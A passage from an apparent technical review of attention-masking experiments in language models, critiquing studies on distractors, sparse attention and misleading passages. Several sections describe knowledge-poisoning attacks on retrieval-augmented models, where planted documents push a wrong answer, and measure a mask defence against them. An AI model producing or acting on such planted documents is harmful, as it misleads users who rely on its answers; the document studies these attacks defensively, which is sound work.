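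In these results, the model still makes its mistakes when the direct link is cut and the indirect routes are open. The direct link might still be enough to cause some of the same mistakes alone, just as either of two redundant heads can be enough to produce an answer. An experimenter could test this by stopping the question text from attending to the distractors while letting the answer position attend to them.

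The experiment also doesn't isolate the question's role. In one place, Huynh and colleagues describe their wide mask as cutting the links from the question to the distractors, but it also covers the instruction about answer format and the tokens that open the model's reply. Any of these three might carry the distraction.

The layer results match the invented example above. Cutting the links in the last layers comes too late to help much, and if they are cut only in the first layers, the text can still attend to the distractors later. For the text mask, the repairs in the three bands add up to 73%, more than the 57% from masking every layer, so some errors can be repaired in more than one band. The difference between 19% and 34% in the early layers suggests that distractors also affect the relevant image, or the markers between images, before they affect the question.

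Cutting attention from all other positions to the distractors in every layer left 24% of the errors. With these links cut, the distractors could affect the answer only by shifting the positions of the other tokens. Some of the remaining errors may also have been on borderline questions, because a single wrong answer among the rotations counted as an error.

### How far the image results carry over

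The last mask in the table comes from earlier research on models that receive several images. It blocks attention between images but still allows attention from the question to every image. It repaired few errors in the middle layers and made more than half of the correct answers wrong. Huynh and colleagues present this as evidence that the text route matters more than links between images.

The comparison is not quite fair, because this mask also applies to the relevant image and cuts every image off from the system message and the first token of the prompt. Heads often put excess attention on the first token, much as BERT's heads do on the separator, so blocking it may itself cause damage. The results also varied by task. On the 89 broken questions from BLINK, a benchmark of basic visual perception, the mask repaired 53%, slightly more than the text mask's 49%, but it still broke 46% of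 the correct answers.

None of the four masks was compared with one that hid an equal number of other tokens. This matters because masking increases the attention weights on everything that remains visible. If a question token gives 12% of its attention to images, and distractors receive 70% of that, hiding the distractors raises its other weights by about 9%. The increase may be much larger in individual heads. The low damage rate shows that the text mask doesn't disrupt the model in general, but the repairs could still come partly from extra attention to the question or the relevant image.

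A training experiment gives weaker evidence for the same route. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give similar answers with and without distractors, and its accuracy with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. The question tokens' attention also shifted from the distractors to the relevant image, mainly in layers 9 to 17. But ordinary training on prompts with distractors produced a similar shift and raised accuracy only to 64.1%, so this shift doesn't explain the whole gain.

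The study gives good reason to expect that, for text passages, cutting only the last position's attention to a distractor will understate the distractor's influence, but it doesn't show by how much. The researchers ran the knockouts on only one model, and the images were meant to be irrelevant, so they resemble off-topic passages more than misleading ones. The researchers also counted right and wrong answers instead of measuring the answer margin, so the figures leave out effects too small to change whether an answer was right.

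### Stopping documents from reading one another

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested a related mask on text as a defense against planted documents. They keep every document visible to the question and cut only the links between documents. The token at position r may read the token at position c if c is not later than r and at least one of these conditions holds:

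- c is in the task instructions;
- r is in the question, in any other material that accompanies it, or in the answer;
- r and c are in the same document.

With three retrieved documents, tokens in the second can attend to the instructions and to their own document, but not to the first. Tokens in the question can attend to all three documents. The mask applies to every head in every layer and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

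The researchers used GPT-4o to write documents that are misleading in the strict sense, because they argue for a wrong answer. For example, one question describes the art of learning from text or speech. The correct answer is natural-language processing, but the planted documents present "Semantic Audio Processing" as the answer. An attack succeeds if the model's answer contains the planted answer, and accuracy is the share of answers that contain the correct one.

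The table shows results for Llama-8B with five documents in the prompt, on 1,000 questions from each dataset. The first figure in each pair is for ordinary attention and the second is for the mask:

| Dataset | Planted documents | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 68% → 41% | 15% → 23% |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 47% → 20% | 54% → 69% |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 41% → 17% | 33% → 37% |
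| HotpotQA | 2 | 77% → 63% | 11% → 13% |
| TriviaQA | 2 | 62% → 46% | 43% → 45% |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 52% → 39% | 25% → 23% |

With one planted document, the mask also roughly halved attack success on Natural Questions for Qwen-7B (50% to 25%), Mistral-7B (55% to 26%) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 (39% to 18%). The size of the effect is uncertain, because in two other experiments in the paper, apparently with the same settings as the Natural Questions row for one planted document, attack success under the mask was 25% and 27% instead of 17%. Those rates are still well below the 41–45% reported for ordinary attention.

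Preventing the planted answer doesn't always produce the right one. On Natural Questions, attack success fell by 24 points but accuracy rose by only 4. The share of answers containing neither the correct answer nor the planted one must have risen from at least 26% to at least 46%, and some of these are probably just different mistakes. Dekel and colleagues suggest that the answers in this group come from the other documents or the model's memory.

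The mask lowers accuracy when all the documents support the answer. Dekel and colleagues gave the models only supporting documents for 1,000 HotpotQA questions that require information from at least two documents. Accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. All three stayed above 70%, so they could still combine facts from separate documents, probably because the question and the answer position can attend to all of them. Accuracy may have fallen because the mask blocks routes between documents that the models normally use, or because the models never saw the mask in training.

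After brief fine-tuning with the mask on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose to 92%, 79% and 80%. Dekel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning fully recovers the loss, but they compare the fine-tuned models with ordinary models that had no such training. Llama's large gain, in particular, may come mostly from practice on HotpotQA rather than the mask.

### Why isolation might help

Dekel and colleagues propose that, under ordinary attention, a planted document can corrupt the internal vectors of the genuine documents. To test this, they saved each genuine document's vectors from one run with ordinary attention and one with the mask. They then inserted each set of vectors into the model with all other documents hidden, and measured the probability of the correct answer's first token. This probability averaged 0.049 with vectors from ordinary attention and 0.060 with vectors from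 the masked run. The difference is small but statistically significant, so contact between documents appears to make genuine ones slightly less useful.

But this can't explain the main results. In the main experiments with one planted document, that document comes last, just before the question, so tokens in the genuine documents can't attend to it even without the mask.

Results from reordering the documents support this objection. If corruption of the genuine documents were the main problem, the mask should help most when the planted document comes first, because all the others can then attend to it. On Natural Questions with Llama and five documents, the mask reduced attack success from 42% to 28% with the planted document first and from 45% to 27% with it last. The mask therefore helped at least as much when the planted document came last, where no genuine document could attend to it.

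Other explanations are possible. A planted document at the end can attend to the genuine documents, which may make it look more relevant to the question. Genuine documents may also weaken one another through the links between them, which the mask cuts too. Or attention from the question may be distributed differently when the model has processed each document separately. Cutting only the links between the planted document and the others, and then only the links among the genuine ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

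The defense also worked better when the planted document was unlike the genuine ones. Dekel and colleagues compared the documents' average vectors on Natural Questions, using planted documents chosen to be unlike the retrieved ones. The mask cut attack success from 34% to 8% when the planted document was clearly separate from the rest, and from 39% to 16% when it wasn't. The mask would therefore be less effective against an attacker who imitates the retrieved documents.

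Isolating documents worked fairly well, but isolating images made more than half of the correct answers wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that tokens in every document could still attend to the instructions at the start of the prompt, whereas the image mask blocked attention to all earlier tokens. The image mask also covered only some layers, so the model had to process the same images in two different ways.

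The results show that attention links between documents can affect whether the model gives the answer a misleading passage supports. They don't measure how much of the planted document's influence travels over those links. The mask still lets the question and the answer position attend fully to the planted document, which may be why it is less effective against several planted documents. With three planted documents among ten, the mask reduced attack success on Natural Questions only from 55% to 43%.

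### Checking a cut against a sham

A sham control repeats an intervention on something that shouldn't matter. For attention knockout, the experimenter hides the tokens of interest from an attention head in one run and comparable other tokens in another. If the answer changes equally in both runs, the effect probably comes from masking in general. If it changes only in the first, the answer depends on the head's access to the tokens of interest.

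*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) uses this control in a study of medical coding. The model, Qwen3-14B, receives a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes. It reasons in text and then writes the codes that apply, one character at a time. Each character has its own margin, which measures how much higher the model scores it than the alternatives.

Some of these choices are between similar codes, such as N18.9 and N18.1 when the model has already mentioned N18.1. At these points, head 30.11 gave 33% of its attention to earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking the head from attending to those mentions removed all of its effect on the choice. Another head, 28.21, attends to the part of the list that contains the chosen group of diagnoses, and blocking that part removed 70% of its effect. Blocking matched other tokens removed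 none of either head's effect.

The sham makes this stronger evidence about a link than a mask alone, but how much it helps depends on which properties of the target tokens the experimenter matches. If a head gives 33% of its attention to the target tokens, hiding them raises its remaining weights by about half. Hiding the same number of other tokens that together receive only 2% raises the rest by about 2%. A sham matched only on the number of tokens therefore barely controls for the redistribution of attention in this case. A second sham could instead hide tokens that receive as much attention as the targets.

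A sham also can't show which part of a token's information the head uses. Saha Roy replaced the earlier code in the reasoning text with either filler or another code. Both edits lowered the margin, with no detectable difference between them. The head may use the identity of the similar code, or the edits may disrupt the surrounding text.

These tests measure how the model reads a list of codes and its own earlier writing, not whether it uses the evidence in the discharge summary, which is the closest equivalent of a gold passage here.

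### Evidence that has already spread

Saha Roy tested the evidence separately and got a different result. He hid the relevant parts of the discharge summary from selected heads and detected no selective effect. But he applied this mask only while the model was writing, and by then information from the evidence may have reached other positions.

During prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt and stores keys and values for every position in every layer. It then writes one token at a time, a stage called decoding, in which each new token attends to those stored keys and values. If later positions in the prompt attended to the evidence during prefill, their stored values may already contain some of its information. Hiding the evidence tokens only during decoding leaves any such information available, a limitation Saha Roy acknowledges.

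The experiment therefore can't determine why there was no effect. The model may not have relied on that evidence, other heads may have read it, or the selected heads may have obtained the same information elsewhere.

When a model reasons before answering, its written reasoning can also carry evidence to the answer. Saha Roy found that for 36% of the diagnosis groups Qwen3-14B named, the model could already give the right group if forced to answer during its reasoning, just before it wrote the code. The median lead was seven tokens. The heads responsible were mostly in the middle layers and gave 25% of their attention to the discharge summary. Switching off 16 of them over a short stretch of reasoning eliminated the model's preference for the right group in the forced answer. But when he left the rest of the original reasoning in place, the preference at the point where the model wrote the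 code fell by only 23% as much as it had in the forced answer. Later heads could evidently recover most of the decision, probably by attending to the reasoning text.

Huynh and colleagues applied their masks during prefill, and the model answered with a single letter straight after the prompt, which avoided the problem of copies stored before masking begins. Their masks in layers 9 to 17 still did not remove information that had reached the question tokens in layers 0 to 8. Dekel and colleagues also cut the links in every layer before the documents could exchange information.

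To apply the same method to a misleading passage, an experimenter would need to start the mask during prefill and keep it on while the model writes. To compare the direct and indirect routes, the experimenter would block attention to the passage from the question, then from the answer position, then from both. Repeating each cut on another passage of similar length, position and attention weight would provide a sham control. With reasoning models, the experimenter would also have to have the model regenerate its reasoning under the mask, since the original reasoning may already repeat what the passage said.

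## Forcing gold or misleading blocks into a sparse attention mask

Attention knockout hides a passage from a model that would otherwise attend to the whole prompt. Models with sparse attention skip text in ordinary use, because each query attends to only a selected part of the context. On a long prompt, the selection may omit the gold passage, or it may include a misleading passage without the gold one that would normally compete with it. Ren and colleagues (August 2026) try to measure how this selection changes the influence of particular pieces of text. They mainly use forced-inclusion masking, which forces one block or another into the selection, and compare the resulting answer margins.

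### How a selector chooses what the model reads

Ordinary (dense) attention scores every query against every earlier key, so its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Sparse attention avoids much of this computation. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025), a comparison of six sparse methods that need no extra training, found that larger sparse models outperformed smaller dense ones with the same amount of computation.

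The block-sparse version, which *SAS* (2026) sets out formally, works in four steps:

1. Divide the context into blocks of consecutive tokens, often 64 or 128 tokens each.
2. For each query, have a selector give every block a relevance score.
3. Keep the K blocks with the highest scores.
4. Run ordinary attention over the tokens in those blocks and ignore the rest.

Leaving out a block raises the attention weights on the others, just as masking does. Sparse attention usually selects blocks separately in each layer and in each head or group of heads, so one head may attend to a passage that another skips.

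Many designs also include certain blocks regardless of their score, such as the first block of the prompt and the text just before the query. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports forcing such blocks in early experiments but removing most of this forced inclusion from the final design. This change had little effect on quality, and the trained model still often selected those blocks.

Selectors differ mainly in how they score blocks. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) reviews several and finds that all of them keep the top-scoring blocks and drop the rest, even when the last block kept scored almost the same as the first one dropped.

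A cheap score can also rank the blocks wrongly. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, studied a selector that averages the keys over short windows of text and scores the averages. They explain its errors with two blocks of L tokens. In one, a single key scores Δ higher than its neighbors. In the other, every key scores slightly higher, by δ. The block with the single strong key would receive more attention weight in total whenever

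Δ > δ + log L

but a selector that averages over w keys ranks the other block first whenever

Δ < wδ

With 64-token blocks, 32-token windows and δ = 0.5, any lead between about 4.7 and 16 is large enough to give the block the most attention but too small to get it selected. At a lead of 10, the skipped block would have received about 200 times the attention of the block selected instead.

Zhang and Chen measured the accuracy lost to this kind of selector in InfLLM-V2-8B. The model had to find the value for one key in 32,000 tokens of similar-looking lines. Accuracy was 97.8% with dense attention and 63.1% with the selector. They then replaced the selector's choices at the question and answer tokens with the blocks that actually had the most attention weight. Accuracy rose to 95.3% with the same number of blocks, so the loss came almost entirely from reading the wrong blocks rather than too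 few.

Most of the damage occurred in 3 of the model's 64 head groups, in which heads share one set of keys. Giving only those three groups dense attention raised accuracy to 96.0%, while giving it to only the other 61 raised accuracy to 65.2%.

### The same accuracy from different evidence

The selector that did badly on look-alike lines barely affected scores on ordinary question answering. In the same study, InfLLM-V2-8B scored 41.2% with the selector and 39.5% with dense attention on PopQA, 44.7% and 42.5% on Natural Questions, and 41.5% and 42.5% on HotpotQA. The average is about one percentage point higher with the selector. Testing on only these three datasets would probably miss the harm it does on look-alike lines.

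Accuracy can stay flat because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a dense model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A selector might skip the gold passage in 8 of those 80, causing errors, and skip a distractor in 8 of the other 20, correcting the answers. The score is still 80, but 8 of the correct answers are now to different questions.

Accuracy can also stay the same because the margin moves without crossing zero. If a gold passage shifts the margin by −4 under dense attention but by only −1 under sparse attention, the answer may be the same in both cases. Assuming the margin starts at zero and the effects are additive, a misleading passage that adds 2 would then flip the answer only under sparse attention.

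On Qwen3-8B, *KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for compressing the KV cache, the model's store of keys and values for earlier tokens. Methods with similar average scores failed on different questions. Multiplying the attention to the evidence by four corrected 29.2% of 96 failures, compared with 6.3% for a sham boost of the same size, so weak access to the evidence caused at least some of the errors.

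In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) found that compressed models often gave the right final answer with written reasoning that no longer supported it. Ren and colleagues set out to measure how the influence of a misleading passage changes compared with that of a gold one, which neither of the other two studies measures.

### Replaying a recorded choice of blocks

Their first experiment uses the method from *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (Ohayon, Lamprecht and colleagues, 2025). The method calculates all the query-key scores exactly, then compares the highest score in each block with a preset threshold. If that score is too low, the model never loads the block's values. This made Llama-3.1-8B up to 1.13 times faster on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, and lowered its accuracy by 1.1%.

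Ren and colleagues record which blocks the model selected and call the record a route, although it lists what each head could read and not the path that the information then took. They rerun the same prompt with the recorded route to check that the replay machinery changes nothing, a step known as identity replay. They then run it with two altered routes, one that forces in the gold evidence and one that forces in the wrong evidence. The reported gap is

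margin on the wrong route − margin on the forced-gold route

They tested four models on two tasks. In SCBench-KV, the model looks up a key's value in a long list, and in SciFact, it decides whether scientific evidence supports or refutes a claim. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly, which left 58 per model for SCBench-KV and 99 or 100 for SciFact. The table shows the average gap with 25% and 50% of the blocks discarded. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

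| Model | SCBench-KV, 25% | SCBench-KV, 50% | SciFact, 25% | SciFact, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.005* | +0.068 | +0.638 | +0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.022 | +0.074 | −0.136* | −0.079* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.112 | +0.128 | +1.550 | +1.827 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.087 | +0.047 | +2.078 | +1.635 |

In 13 of the 16 cells, the gap was clearly positive, from 0.022 to 2.078. Identity replay never changed an answer.

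The size of the effect varies widely by task. A gap of 2.078 makes the odds of the wrong answer about eight times higher, while a gap of 0.022 raises them by about 2%. On SCBench-KV, no gap was larger than 0.13. Ren and colleagues say the replay changed the model's decisions in 13 of 16 cells, but these figures are average margins, and a shift of 0.022 can change a decision only when the two answers are almost tied.

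Identity replay is the right control, but counting changed answers can miss small faults in the replay. A fault that moved every margin by 0.05 would probably change few or no answers, yet it would be as large as some of the SCBench-KV effects. Comparing the margins before and after identity replay would be a stricter check.

The experiment shows that the choice of blocks can affect the answer. It doesn't show whether a misleading passage has more or less influence under sparse attention than under dense attention, because the gap compares two altered sparse runs. Any model that uses its context should move towards the wrong answer when wrong evidence replaces gold evidence. A positive gap could come from the wrong evidence, the loss of the gold evidence, or both.

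### Three cards that differ by one token

The second experiment adds a dense comparison and uses a much more controlled piece of text. Ren and colleagues put three cards in each prompt, each exactly 128 tokens long, the same as a block:

- The benign card repeats one whitespace token and contains nothing else.
- The gold card is identical except for one token near the middle, which is the label of the correct answer.
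- The poison card has the label of a chosen wrong answer in the same place.

The cards appear in all six possible orders, so no card benefits from being last. The labels also rotate among the candidate answers, which keeps a model's general preference for one label from looking like an effect of the card.

The forced-inclusion procedure is as follows:

1. Run the sparse model and record which blocks it selects in each layer and head. Call the number of blocks K.
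2. Build a core of K − 1 blocks from the instructions, the question and filler. The core contains none of the cards.
3. Add one card to bring the number back to K.
4. Rerun the whole model on the same prompt with this selection and record the answer margin M.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each of the other cards, using the same core.

The main measure is

H3 = M_P − M_B

where M_P is the margin with the poison card visible and M_B is the margin with the benign card visible. The two runs have the same prompt and the same number of visible blocks, and the swapped blocks differ by a single token. Ren and colleagues also compare the poison card with the gold card (H1) and with a separate filler card (H2).

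This design replaces the hidden block with another of the same length, so the number of tokens sharing the attention stays the same, whereas a knockout reduces it. This makes the difference between the two margins much easier to attribute to the wrong label.

The drawback is that the poison card isn't much like a misleading passage. It contains a label surrounded by whitespace and gives no reason to believe that the label is correct. Since contextual entrainment makes a model more likely to output almost any word in the prompt, H3 could be positive even if the model doesn't treat the card as evidence.

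### Comparing the sparse effect with the dense one

Ren and colleagues measured the same label under dense attention, where every block is visible. There they couldn't swap one visible block for another, so they replaced the wrong label in the poison card with filler and recorded how much the margin changed. They then subtracted one effect from the other:

Delta = H3 sparse − H3 dense

Delta is positive when the wrong label had more influence in the sparse runs and negative when it had more influence in the dense runs. They call this dense calibration. The table shows Delta for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over 64 questions per cell. An asterisk again marks an interval that includes zero.

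| Model and task | 25% of blocks discarded | 50% discarded | 75% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SCBench-KV | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.93 |
| Llama, SCBench-KV | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3, SciFact | +0.19 | +0.08* | −0.08* |
| Llama, SciFact | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

For Llama, the wrong label always had less influence in the sparse runs. Qwen3's results depended on the task and the amount of compression. In three of the four rows, Delta rose as the model discarded more blocks, most strongly for Qwen3 on SCBench-KV. In the remaining row it fell, although two of its three values are too close to zero for their sign to be clear.

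Ren and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Signal concentration increases the influence of text that survives the selection. Integration loss reduces the influence of text because the model can no longer connect it to the discarded blocks. They argue that heavier compression shifts the balance towards concentration.

Part of this effect may be arithmetic. Suppose a head gives the poison card 2% of its attention when everything is visible. If the mask removes filler that received 60%, the card's share rises to 5%. More compression would then raise Delta even if the model processed the card in the same way.

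### The gold card is visible in only one of the two arms

A more serious problem is that Delta compares the wrong label's influence when the right label is hidden with its influence when both are visible. Each forced selection contains only one card, so the poison card appears without the gold card, while the dense runs show all three cards.

The following invented margins show why this matters. They all describe the same model:

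| Labels the model can read | Answer margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Gold only | −3 |
| Poison only | +2 |
| Both | −2.5 |

In the sparse arm, where the gold card is out of view, swapping the benign card for the poison card moves the margin from 0 to +2, so H3 is +2. In the dense arm, where the gold card is in view, adding the wrong label moves the margin from −3 to −2.5, so H3 is only +0.5. Delta is then +1.5, which by Ren and colleagues' reading means sparse attention has amplified the wrong label. But in this example, sparse and dense attention differ only in which labels the model can read.

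The error can go in either direction. If the margin with both labels were −0.5 instead of −2.5, the wrong label would add 2.5 in the dense arm, and Delta would be −0.5. Without knowing how the two labels interact, nobody can tell how much of a reported Delta comes from the missing gold card.

The effects of forcing gold and misleading blocks probably interact. In the earlier single-head example, two passages competed for a fixed amount of attention, so the influence of one depended on the other. A model that can read the right label may also give less weight to a wrong one in later layers.

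Ren and colleagues could fix this with the existing cards. They could force in the gold and poison cards, then the gold and benign cards, using a core of K − 2 blocks both times. The difference between the two runs would be the wrong label's sparse effect with the gold card visible, which they could fairly compare with the dense effect. They could also replace the gold label with filler in the dense arm to match the original sparse runs. Doing both would show how the gold card and sparsity each change the poison card's influence. A test that leaves only one passage visible is also useful, as experiments on sufficient evidence show, but it needs a matching dense run.

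It is also unclear how thoroughly the forced selection hides the gold card. Ren and colleagues describe the selector as acting at the final query row, at the end of the prompt. If earlier tokens could still attend to every card, the right label might have reached the answer through the question, as the distractor images did in the knockout experiments. The two arms would then be more alike than the invented margins in the table suggest, but H3 in the sparse arm would miss part of the poison card's indirect influence.

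### The check at zero compression

Ren and colleagues argue that swapping blocks and rewriting a token measure the same thing, because when the model discards nothing, the two methods give the same answers and their H3 values differ by only 0.044 on average.

When every block is visible, forcing blocks into the mask can't be meaningfully compared with rewriting the token. Forcing in the poison card and forcing in the benign card produce the same selection on the same prompt, so the margin can't change and H3 must be zero. Rewriting the token, by contrast, gave an H3 of 4.48 for Qwen3 on SCBench-KV.

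Elsewhere, Ren and colleagues describe the 0.044 as the difference between two software implementations of dense attention, which makes more sense. On that reading, the check shows that the software is reliable, but it does not test whether hiding a block is equivalent to rewriting one of its tokens.

### What the statistical tests were testing

Ren and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses that pooled the results across models, tasks and compression levels. None of the three tests found an effect (p = 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541). They call this "a feature, not a gap," because positive and negative cells cancel when averaged, which they argue is why aggregate results are misleading.

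They then ran 32 tests on separate cells and subgroups, which they correctly label as exploratory. After they corrected for the number of tests, 31 were significant in the positive direction. These tests concern H1, H2 and H3 in the sparse runs, not Delta. They show that a model favors the wrong answer more when it can read the wrong label than when it can read the right label or filler. The same is true of dense attention, so these results don't show that sparsity changed anything.

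In the table, 10 of the 12 confidence intervals for Delta exclude zero, so the sparse and dense runs clearly gave different results. It is still unknown how much of the difference comes from sparsity and how much from the missing gold card.

The explanation that the signs cancel is also doubtful. Across the eight cells with 25% or 50% of blocks discarded, Delta is negative in five and averages −0.29. That is not close to zero, given that most of the individual intervals extend only about 0.1 on either side. A one-sided test for a positive effect would give a p-value like 0.995 if the data showed a negative effect. If the pooled test of the poison card was one-sided in this way, its result suggests that the wrong label had less influence in the sparse runs overall.

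### The selector's preference and the isolated card

To support the idea of signal concentration, Ren and colleagues counted how often the selector picked each card when no blocks were forced. It picked the gold and poison cards equally often, 75–79% of the time, and the benign card 47–67% of the time. On average, the selector kept 62.5% of all blocks in these runs.

The near-identical rates for gold and poison are useful because they indicate that the selector responds to the presence of a label, whether it is right or wrong. The advantage over the benign card is less impressive, especially for Llama, where it is only 8 to 13 percentage points. A block of whitespace is also a very easy competitor, whereas real prompts contain distractors that look relevant.

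These rates can't explain Delta, however, because the forced selections always include the card under test, whether or not the selector would have picked it. For Qwen3 on SCBench-KV with 25% of blocks discarded, the selector chose the labeled card 99.4% of the time, although Delta was −0.31. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the two forces pulling in opposite directions, but the two figures don't need to be reconciled because they come from different runs.

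The 99.4% figure also fits poorly with the claim that heavier compression strengthens concentration. The average across both compression levels was about 76%. If the two levels count equally, the selector picked the card only about 52% of the time when it kept half of the blocks, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The main evidence for integration loss is a test in which Ren and colleagues cut all attention links between the poison card and the rest of the prompt, in both directions. The wrong label's effect fell from 4.48 to zero in all 1,536 runs. They present this and the sparse result of 4.09 as a dose-response relationship, in which the effect shrinks as the card loses more connections.

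But attention is the only way information moves between positions. If no other position can attend to the card, its label can't affect the answer, whichever theory of sparse attention is correct. A nonzero result would have meant that the mask was faulty. The test therefore confirms that the mask works but provides no evidence about integration loss.

A more informative version would block attention between the card and the other text in the context but let the answer position attend to the card directly. If the effect fell sharply, that would mean the card's influence depends on its connections to other blocks. The mask that Dekel and colleagues used to keep documents from attending to one another is a model for this, since it leaves every document visible to the question and the answer.

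### Cards with real evidence

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with cards that contain task material, using 16 questions per cell. On SCBench-KV, the gold card holds the key in the question with its correct value, and the poison card holds a different key with its own value. On SciFact, the cards contain passages from the evidence. These are the values of Delta:

| Model and task | 25% of blocks discarded | 50% discarded |
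|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SCBench-KV | −2.15 | −2.01 |
| Llama, SCBench-KV | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Qwen3, SciFact | −1.36* | −1.95 |
| Llama, SciFact | −0.37 | −0.36 |

All eight values are negative, and only one interval includes zero. When the cards contained real text, the wrong material consistently had less influence in the sparse runs than in the dense ones. Real text is closer to practical use than a label surrounded by whitespace, and these results don't support the worry that sparse attention amplifies misleading passages.

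Integration loss is a reasonable explanation, because a model may need to connect a passage with other text before using it. The missing gold card is another, since these runs have the same imbalance as the earlier ones. The sample is also small, at sixteen questions per cell, and the intervals for Qwen3 on SciFact are nearly three points wide.

More compression made almost no difference for Llama. On SCBench-KV, the estimate and both ends of its interval are the same to two decimal places at both compression levels. Perhaps the additional discarded blocks contained only filler that didn't affect Llama's output, but such a close match needs an explanation.

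The poison cards may not have been misleading in the strict sense. On SCBench-KV, the card is a pair with a different key, which isn't presented as an answer to the question, so it is only a distractor. For SciFact, the main text describes the poison card as evidence for the opposite label, but the appendix describes it as the first distractor passage. Evidence for the wrong answer could easily have a different effect from an off-target passage.

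### Deleting tokens from the cache

The third experiment replaces block selection with cache eviction, which deletes individual tokens from the KV cache. Ren and colleagues tested two eviction methods, SnapKV and Expected Attention, on 100 SciFact questions that the models had answered correctly. They added misleading passages and compared the poisoning rate with and without eviction.

The rate fell in all eight combinations of model, method and compression level, by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.0 to 16.4 points for Qwen3-8B.

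Ren and colleagues describe this as converging evidence that compression changes a model's susceptibility to poisoning, which is accurate but omits the direction of the change. Compression made the models less susceptible in these tests, which matches the results on the real-evidence cards but not the large positive Delta for Qwen3 on SCBench-KV. The three experiments are consistent only in showing that compression changes susceptibility, and almost any intervention on a model's attention would produce some change.

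A lower poisoning rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that has lost part of every passage will be harder both to mislead and to inform. The experiment would therefore also need to measure how much compression reduces the benefit of a gold passage. That reduction could well differ from the reduction in poisoning, since *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that different kinds of instruction in a prompt degrade at different rates.

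A different test suggests that SnapKV can instead make a model more susceptible to misleading content. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Ai and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into a model's reasoning and checked whether its final answer stayed the same. The answer stayed the same 91.1% of the time with the full cache and 30.0% of the time with SnapKV. The compression was extreme, keeping only 256 tokens, and it also cut accuracy from 56.7% to 26.7%, so much of the instability may reflect general damage. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that cache eviction generally lowers susceptibility.

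### Other inconsistencies

Several statements in the audit contradict one another. The least important contradiction concerns the direction of the trend. Ren and colleagues say that every cell moves towards a more positive Delta at higher compression, but in the same paragraph they say that three of the four do, which is what the table shows.

According to the method description, the dense runs used the same modified attention code as the sparse runs, with nothing discarded, but according to the appendix, they used the standard implementation. The two implementations differ by only 0.044 on average, so the discrepancy hardly matters for the larger values, but it could matter for the Qwen3 results of +0.08 and −0.08 on SciFact.

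A third discrepancy affects a central figure, the Delta for Qwen3 on SCBench-KV with 25% of blocks discarded. The reported Delta is −0.31, but subtracting the reported dense effect (4.48) from the sparse effect (4.09) gives −0.39, and rounding can't explain the gap. Both values are negative, and −0.39 lies inside the reported interval. The figures may come from separate runs.

The audit's acknowledgments say that the work benefited from Agon, an autonomous research system, but not which parts did. *Agon* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and draft papers, and no human writes any code. All four people who wrote the audit also helped develop Agon.

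Sun and colleagues list 22 ways the system fails, including designing experiments poorly and attributing results to plausible but false causes. They rate both as invisible without human scientific judgment. The isolation test and the missing gold card look like errors of this kind, but people make them too, and the acknowledgment doesn't establish who designed these experiments. The acknowledgment is mainly a reason to check the code and raw results before relying on the numbers.

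No one appears to have published a reply to the audit or a replication of it. Zhang and Chen cite it in one sentence, to say that sparsity can change what a model relies on in ways that average accuracy hides, but they don't repeat its experiments. Their own results are stronger evidence for that point, because they changed which blocks the model reads while keeping the number of blocks fixed, and confirmed that their code, when inactive, reproduces the original selections exactly. However, they measured only whether the model found the right answer, so how sparse attention changes the influence of a misleading passage is still unknown.

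## Keeping only some passages to see which the answer needs

Ren and colleagues knew which card held the right label because they had planted it. With an ordinary prompt, researchers have to find out which passages the answer depends on, and their method should first be tested on prompts where those passages are known. Allchin, an independent researcher, generated contexts in which he knew which records determined the answer. He then hid either one record at a time or all but a few, and compared the results with the model's attention.

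One practical reason to shorten a long context is to save memory. Shortening it requires a selector, a small network that chooses which blocks of text to keep. Developers commonly train selectors to imitate the attention of a model that reads the full context, which works only if that model attends to the text needed for the answer.

### Five tasks with known evidence

Each context has 32 blocks of eight tokens. A block holds one record, which consists of a two-token key and a one-token value, plus filler. In most tasks the query gives a key and the model has to predict its value. The tasks differ in which records matter:

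| Task | What determines the answer | What is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Unique retrieval | The only record with the key | That block |
| Latest write | The last of several records with the key | That block |
| Duplicate evidence | Any of several identical records | Any one of those blocks |
| Chain | Two pointers and a final value | All three blocks |
| Counting | The number of records in a named family | Every block in the family |

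In the latest-write task, the earlier records hold different values, so these outdated records are misleading in the strict sense.

Allchin trained five 10.7-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. Most learned all five tasks well, but one answered only 7% of chain questions correctly, so the chain results cover the other four.

He trained the models with full attention and then froze them, because a model trained together with a selector can adapt to whatever the selector keeps. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) describes this problem in a model with 31 million parameters. When the model and selector were trained together, replacing the selector's scores with random noise had little effect. A selector trained afterwards on a frozen model closed more than 94% of the gap between random and ideal selection.

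### Hiding one block, or all the others

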